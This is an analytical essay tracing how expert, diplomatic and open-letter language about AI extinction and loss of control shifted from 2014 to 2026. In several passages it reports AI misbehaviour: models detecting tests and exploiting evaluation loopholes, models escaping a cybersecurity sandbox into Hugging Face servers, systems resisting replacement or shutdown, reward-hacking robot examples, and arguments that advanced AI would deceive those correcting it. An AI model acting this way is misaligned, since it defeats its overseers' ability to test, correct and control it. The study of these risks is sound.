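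Comparing the International AI Safety Report with the summit declarations helps separate what scientists thought from what diplomats could agree on. The report had the same sponsors as the declarations and appeared at about the same times, but scientists wrote it. Governments at Bletchley asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio chaired both full editions, each with about a hundred expert contributors. The first came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each about two weeks before a summit.

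The 2025 edition treated loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario. It reported that experts broadly agreed existing systems could not cause it but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to deserve attention.

The following year's report still judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but said they were improving in relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also said that models had more often begun to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass its safety checks and still be dangerous.

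The scientists' description became somewhat darker between the two editions, while the declarations went from one mention of risk to none. If official language had followed the science, the New Delhi declaration would have included more about control than the Paris one. This divergence is the best evidence that the declarations changed for political reasons.

The report is a cautious standard for comparison, however, because it also had to represent many experts and be acceptable to many governments. The scientists at the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 described existing systems in stronger terms. The two positions are compatible, since a system can resist control in a test without being able to escape control permanently. But a reader of the Shanghai statement alone would think scientific opinion had moved further than the report suggests.

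### Washington in autumn 2026

American officials had to address the risk of human extinction in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called such fears a "doom loop". In Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he attributed them to "fear of data centers, fear of change". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

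Michael was not a neutral judge. He was leading the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, and had helped lead its failed negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use. The Pentagon had then declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic had sued. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US Commerce Department's AI centre, had left the government and could speak for himself. He took the warning more seriously. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that recent progress had created a meaningful risk.

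Trump was more dismissive than Michael. He rejected the extinction warnings and said his priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Within days he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, CNA reported in *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He thought the only guardrails necessary were a smart president and the United States itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

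Less than two weeks later, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump then met AI executives on 29 September and afterwards called for "tremendous self-regulation", according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). No scientific finding explains these shifts. The pressures that month included a public scare, an approaching election and a negotiation with China.

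The White House also said that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*, explained that Trump's order on the term binds only federal agencies. American official documents may now use "super intelligence" for any AI, so measuring their tone by counting words could be misleading.

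Members of Congress were more alarmed than the president. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on the threat. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz wrote that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that legislators had realised they could win favour with voters by cracking down on AI.

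Just after the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed slower development, David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that this would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies.

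### Beijing, from July to November 2026

Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". Chinese official writers had already begun to write about loss of control, though they were not calling for a halt. In July, two OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, opened by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened.

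The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. It also cites the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. 钟言 concluded that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. The official press was now directly repeating a scientist's warning. The warning also served a political purpose, because the writer presented the incident as proof that the American approach to AI paid too little attention to safety.

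By October the concern had appeared in policy documents. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told 张勇 (2026) that the AI safety framework China issued in September named loss of control as a risk.

The starkest language appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, the essay warned, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, in jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. According to the same post, some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and the essay may represent the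 journal's view rather than a new policy.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and follows examples of faked audio of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. In the next sentence, 青原 argues that such risks cross borders and that no single country can manage them alone. The essay then criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and praises a new international AI organisation in Shanghai. The warning is thus part of an argument for the kind of global governance that China favours. This gives the Party a reason to express the concern, though the concern may still be sincere.

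The essay's remedies are also milder than its warning. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), an extract on the journal's website, calls for safety red lines, for AI to remain under human control, and for room for industry to experiment. It does not propose slowing development. The scientists of the Beijing dialogue had also proposed red lines, but the phrase is so common in Chinese politics that the shared wording is weak evidence of a link.

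Three days after the essay appeared, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi wanted the two countries to address the security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", two months after he had rejected guardrails altogether. The only specific commitment, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, came from his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). jacquesthibs noted that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

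## Open letters and joint statements

Open letters can be blunter than summit declarations. Governments negotiate a declaration before they sign it, whereas the organisers of a letter write the text first and then look for signatories. Experts who dislike the letter can decline to sign, but the list of signatories doesn't show who refused.

Five open letters and joint statements span 2015 to 2026. The Future of Life Institute organised the research letter of January 2015, the pause letter of March 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, appeared in May 2023. Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

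| Text | Benefit and harm | Worst outcome named | How soon | Confidence | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | "Huge" benefits, vague harms | "Potential pitfalls" | No date | Sure of progress, silent on the odds of harm | Research |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mostly harm, with a hopeful ending | People lose control of civilisation and machines replace them | A dangerous race is already under way | Firm about the race; the worst outcomes are questions | A pause of at least six months |
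| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Harm only | Extinction | No date | No probability | A global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Benefits first, then a long list of harms | "Even potential human extinction" | Companies aim for superintelligence "in the coming decade" | "Potential" | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Benefits first, then one main harm | AI outruns human understanding and control | Companies "could be close" to automating AI research | "A real risk" | Tools for slowing down |

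The requests were first for research, then for a pause, for treating AI risk as a global priority, for a prohibition, and finally for tools to slow AI development. The prohibition requested in 2025 is the strictest, while the 2026 request would not yet require any company to do anything. The worst outcomes named also became more severe and then less so, with the most severe appearing in the middle of the series.

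Some dates on the Future of Life Institute's website differ from the release dates, which can confuse the order of these statements. The page for the 2015 letter is dated 28 October 2015, nine months after the letter's release. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) reported on 30 March that it had come out the day before. The institute's press release for the 2025 statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the release on 22 October 2025.

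### Research, January 2015

The 2015 open letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" listed recent successes in speech recognition, translation and self-driving vehicles, but described no specific dangers. It recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and an attached document gave examples.

The Future of Life Institute's open letters became much more critical of commercial incentives between 2015 and 2023. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) described a "virtuous cycle" in which, once a technology becomes valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment in research. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (2023) treated commercial competition as central to the problem.

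The signatories disagreed deeply about the risk. Horvitz, Selman and Tom Mitchell had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, which the signatories described as an earlier project with the same motive. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the three founders of DeepMind also signed, as did Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. All of them could support a request for research, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

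Paul Christiano, who signed the letter as a graduate student, published an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei the next year, as Chivers (2026) recalls in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The letter may have encouraged such work, but several of its signatories were already doing it.

### A pause, March 2023

The pause letter was the first of the five to ask particular companies to stop doing something. Its signatories wanted all AI laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that they were followed.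 Other AI development could continue.

The letter justified its timing by quoting OpenAI, which had written that at some point developers might need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now."

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" raises the worst outcomes indirectly, as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" A signatory could endorse that question without believing that loss of control was likely. Earlier questions concern propaganda and jobs, so people with quite different worries could find theirs in the list.

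More than 1,200 people, including Musk, had signed the letter by the day after publication. By 31 March, four experts whose work it cited had raised objections, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The total number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months, but the Future of Life Institute now displays 31,810, perhaps because it has removed names it could not verify.

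The laboratories did not pause. Hardly any of the early signatories seem to have expected them to.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred who had public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 (26%) took part, 21 in interviews and the rest in writing.

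Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

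The experts signed the letter because they wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their rivals were rushing. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and doubted that a thousand signatures would matter by themselves. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders admitted that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

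Everyone who contributed thought AI development was moving too fast, but most were thinking of nearer problems than extinction, such as false information, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the exceptions. He argued that people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

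With 37 volunteers, the survey cannot show what share of all signatories had such reservations. People who disagreed with parts of the letter may also have been especially keen to explain themselves. But Struckman and Kupiec found clear cases of disagreement, and a few are enough to establish that a signature does not mean agreement with every line.

Vardi, who had also signed the 2015 letter, told the students, "Doomsday is not upon us," and wanted action on the "clear and present danger". A historian who had only the two lists of signatories might instead conclude that he had gone from hope to fear of losing control of civilisation.

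### A global priority, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's statement, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence, so nobody could sign it while rejecting most of the text. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The center wanted to make severe concerns easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. For a worry to be common knowledge, the people who share it must each know that the others do too. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now see that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement.

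Keeping the text to one sentence helped with both aims. A timetable, a probability or a list of proposed laws would have given every reader something to reject, as the pause letter had done. But the sentence reveals little about how worried its signatories were, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement it announced, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had called both risks priorities without claiming they were equally large. The center did check the names more carefully than a mass petition can, confirming each by email or personal contact.

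Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Meta's leaders did not. At least ten prominent signatories of the 2015 letter signed this one too, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hassabis and Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 panel. A change of signatories therefore cannot explain all of the difference between the two texts. The repeat signatories may have grown more worried, or found it easier to say what they already thought.

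*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to judge extreme risks, reports that AI risk soon reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. The statement was probably one of several causes, since governments were also reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### A prohibition, October 2025

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute used the short format to make a far stricter demand. Its 30-word statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

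The 30-word statement describes no harms. Those appear in a paragraph of context above it, which begins with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring, then lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, risks to national security and, last, extinction. The request is the most drastic of the five, but the paragraph describes the danger more cautiously than the request would suggest.

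The statement's supporters disagreed about what it called for. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. News headlines were closer to Tegmark's description. Bloomberg's used the word "ban", and AFP's was *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

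AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the release, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and advisers to both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's announcement did not name any head of a leading AI company among the signatories. Several of those companies openly aim to build superintelligence, which the letter asked governments to outlaw.

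The statement's breadth of support made it politically striking but also makes it weaker evidence of what experts think. Its signature totals measure how well the campaign spread. The institute wrote that more than 15,000 people had signed by that evening. One of its pages later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another showed 134,015.

In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark told reporters that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure appears to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, including any undecided respondents, as an opponent of the race.

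No prohibition followed. In July 2026 the companies' own employees wrote that the world did not even have the tools to slow down together.

### Tools for slowing down, July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They argued that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down by itself.

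The number of signatories had grown to 1,386 by September. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, emphasised that these companies were normally fierce rivals. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, but its best-known AI scientist then was a different person from Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist in 2026. The new signatures from Meta are therefore weak evidence that anyone there had changed their mind.

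The 2026 text is much milder than the 2025 one, although its signatories are closer to the technology. It does not use the words "extinction" or "prohibition". The worst outcome it mentions is AI capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore went further than the employees had.

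The mild wording is a poor guide to how worried the signatories were. It had to be acceptable to staff at competing companies, many of whom depend on AI development for their income. It also had to appeal to an American government hostile to most regulation, which Nolan suggested might explain the careful, slightly vague language.

The signatories' personal comments support this reading. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock and wanted far better coordination to avoid "catastrophic harms". However, only about 100 of the 1,386 signatories commented, and the most worried may have been the most likely to do so.

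The campaigners of 2025 had written of superintelligence in the coming decade. The employees were more urgent about timing, writing that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the research letter of 2015, the extinction statement of 2023 and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The first named no danger, the second warned of extinction, and the third made a practical request in softer language. Because both signed all three, a change in signatories cannot explain the change in tone in their case. Sutskever's comment on the 2026 text also suggests that its softer wording did not reflect less fear on his part, since he expected AI's future power to "require unprecedented measures".

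The request quickly attracted support and confusion. By 30 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. In September, world leaders called for pacing at the United Nations. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre welcomed their calls in *Statement* (2026) but wanted practical solutions.

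Details of what pacing would involve were slow to come. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Amodei ruled out a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quoted that remark and disagreed, arguing for a pause in AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations with China. The vague wording had helped to gather 1,386 signatures but left the question of a pause unresolved.

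Some public language became harsher within weeks. In September, Christiano warned of a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported. That is much stronger than the July text, but the July text needed wording that more than a thousand employees would accept.

Other joint statements that July addressed subjects besides extinction. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) describes a statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives who feared economic change larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution. A third group signed a letter defending open models, which anyone can download and adapt. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not sign it and responded three days later with its own position, which stressed misuse and authoritarian governments.

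### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Many critics of these texts object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The objection is older than the 2023 letters. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk. The editors of *Nature* were sharper in a 2023 editorial, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asking for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

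The organisers of the letters denied that people had to choose between addressing current and future harms. Hendrycks said in the Center for AI Safety's press release that society should deal with misinformation and malicious use as well as the threat to human existence. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice jointly proposed three American policies to address both current and future harms. However, a warning about future harms can distract people from current ones even if its author does not intend it to.

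*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make ordinary readers less concerned about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. If warnings of catastrophe distract individual readers, the catastrophe headlines should have reduced concern about harms such as bias.

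Survey respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Reading headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, also reports this result. It is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, which assumes that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. But respondents read only a few headlines, which is far less exposure than years of news coverage.

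The critics are usually more interested in what governments and companies do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this version of their argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
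- it helps companies to steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from today's real harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues examined whether it occurs, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found the links weak. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explained this more simply than warnings of extinction did. Executives had also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

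Swoboda and colleagues considered the distraction argument largely unsupported, but accepted that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction, so a regulator with a limited budget would have to choose between them. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised three of the five texts in the table, so critics may want an independent assessment. The evidence also consists mainly of selected examples. Public interest in present harms may have held steady or grown since 2023, as they argue, but it might have grown faster without the warnings.

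Another reply is that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. On this view, work on present harms is also work on existential risk. The pause letter cited the paper as support. The argument does not settle how a government should divide its money, because a problem can matter for both reasons and still receive too little.

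The objection remains unresolved as it applies to institutions. The 2026 review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. To answer these questions, researchers would have to track grants, legislative time and regulators' staff before and after the 2023 warnings, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

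## Research agendas

A research agenda lists the problems its authors think a field should work on next. Its main readers are other researchers and the people who fund them, whereas the open letters addressed governments, companies and the public. Agendas became more pessimistic between 2014 and 2026, but less so than the letters, and most remained hopeful. The main exception is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that moved from technical research to arguing for a halt in AI development.

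### Lawsuits and superintelligence, 2014 and 2015

Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, wrote the list of research priorities behind the Future of Life Institute's letter of January 2015. Much of it concerns ordinary problems with useful machines. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, they wrote, car makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They took the huge benefit for granted, and the danger in their example was that the law might hold back a life-saving technology.

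Other near-term topics include unemployment, autonomous weapons, privacy and ways to check that software does what its designers want. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

The second half of the paper covers superhuman AI. Russell and his co-authors argued only that few people could confidently call its probability negligible, not that it was likely. They thought a modest investment in research made sense, just as it makes sense for a homeowner to buy insurance without expecting a fire. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

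"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) never mentions extinction. The worst outcome it describes, losing control of superintelligent systems, appears near the end in a quotation from a Stanford study. The paper rejects the charge that its concerns are "anti-AI" and expresses the belief that researchers can make AI's future impact beneficial.

MIRI had chosen a different starting point a few weeks earlier, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) announced its first agenda on 23 December. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) began, like Bostrom, with the claim that a superintelligent system with almost any goal would seek resources. By default, they argued, it would have reason to take resources that people were using and to deceive anyone who tried to change it. They warned of "catastrophic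 damage" and imagined a system built to cure cancer that kidnaps test subjects, because its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad" but gave it only the goal of finding a cure.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand the alignment problem in theory before anyone built a generally intelligent system, and used chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by examining the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search that tree completely, but programmers know from Shannon's method what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence, including a theory of how a system should reason about a world that contains it.

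They chose problems they considered "tractable", on which researchers could make progress immediately. They also did not assume that smarter-than-human AI would arrive soon. A later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked why anyone should start now if such AI was "likely to be decades away", and answered that building a safe system would require theoretical knowledge that building an unsafe one would not.

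Both agendas quote a 1994 paper by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who predicted that society would reject autonomous machines unless researchers had credible means of making them safe. Russell and his co-authors used the quotation to explain the growing interest in reliable systems. Soares and Fallenstein worried instead that society might fail to reject unsafe systems.

### Accidents and extinction, 2016 to 2021

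Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, turned to the failures of ordinary machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They studied accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design, and set out five problems with proposed experiments for each. They thought AI was likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial". They also thought that people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The gravest harm in their overview comes from machines that control things like industrial processes, where people might be unable to correct or oversee failures.

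The researchers may have had larger fears than they expressed. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggested several reasons why technical writing rarely mentioned existential risk. Most work that could help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their inventions might do, and sensational press coverage put some academics off the subject.

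Critch and Krueger knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, although their list of related work included MIRI's. They focused on human extinction because it is a fairly concrete outcome that almost everyone wants to avoid. Their agenda appeared three years before the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement.

ARCHES is nonetheless measured in tone. Critch and Krueger considered existing systems too limited to cause human extinction, and they did not argue that extinction was likely. They described 29 research directions and discussed the possible harmful side effects of each, without promising that any would succeed.

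The following year Dan Hendrycks, whose centre later published the extinction statement, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with colleagues. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes their agenda as broader than that of Amodei and colleagues. The four problems in Hendrycks's agenda also cover monitoring AI systems and wider effects, such as greater threats to cybersecurity.

### A cleaning robot and an invasive species

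In April 2025 more than 100 people met in Singapore, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) merged over a dozen earlier agendas into one. Its three parts covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth part on preparing society for failures and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

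The update's pages on loss of control describe danger very differently from how Amodei and colleagues did in 2016. Their example was an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because that lets it finish sooner, switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess, or put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop. The robot does damage because its designers gave it a poor objective or a poor way of learning, not because it is hostile to them.

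The remedies are technical too, and Amodei and colleagues were frank about their flaws. To protect the vase, a designer could penalise the robot for the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would also try to stop anyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still can also cause harm, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

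Casper and colleagues described loss of control as leaving people "with no clear path to regaining control". It might happen because AI systems undermine safeguards in pursuit of their own goals, because people deliberately release highly independent agents, or because institutions gradually cede influence to AI. They reported credible fears among scientists that some systems might soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

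The broken vase results from a designer's mistake, and a person can clean it up. In a loss of control, a system can work against its operators, who may have no way to reverse what it does. The office robot is fictional, but Casper and colleagues cited experiments in which existing AI systems acted to avoid replacement. The researchers still judged that existing capabilities were insufficient for a loss of control.

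In 2016 Amodei and colleagues noted in passing that an agent might block a person from switching it off, and called this "an interesting problem in its own right". Ten years later Casper and colleagues listed resistance to shutdown among the behaviours that researchers were testing for in actual systems. The later text is therefore darker in tone partly because researchers had more to report.

Different people wrote the two documents, which limits the comparison, but Russell and Tegmark co-wrote the 2015 priorities and sat on the steering committee for the 2026 update. In 2015 the near-term discussion of control was mainly about vehicles and weapons, including how software should hand a car back to its driver. In the 2026 update, loss of control had its own section among the risks to assess now. The committee had 14 members and the update had more than 100 contributors, so the change is only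 modest evidence about the two men's own views.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Unlike these researchers, MIRI gave up on research as the main answer, after several reversals. MIRI (2024) recalled in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that it originally aimed, in 2000, to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky and his two co-founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

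MIRI was already warning of human extinction by 2010, when Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that superintelligent machines could cause it by using the Earth's resources for their own goals. But they did not see it as their job to predict whether AI would go well or badly. They expected that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to competitors, so they put their effort into designing AI with stable, benevolent motives. MIRI later changed its estimate of its chances of success and what it asked the world to do.

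MIRI followed its 2014 agenda with a second in 2016, on systems that learn from data, and planned to divide its time about equally between the two. In 2017 it began to look for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than existing machine learning, and kept most of this work private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the problem, because success would be useless if it came after AGI.

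In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment researchers were "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It planned to continue some research but give priority to policy and public communication. Its goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop development later. However, its leaders also wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

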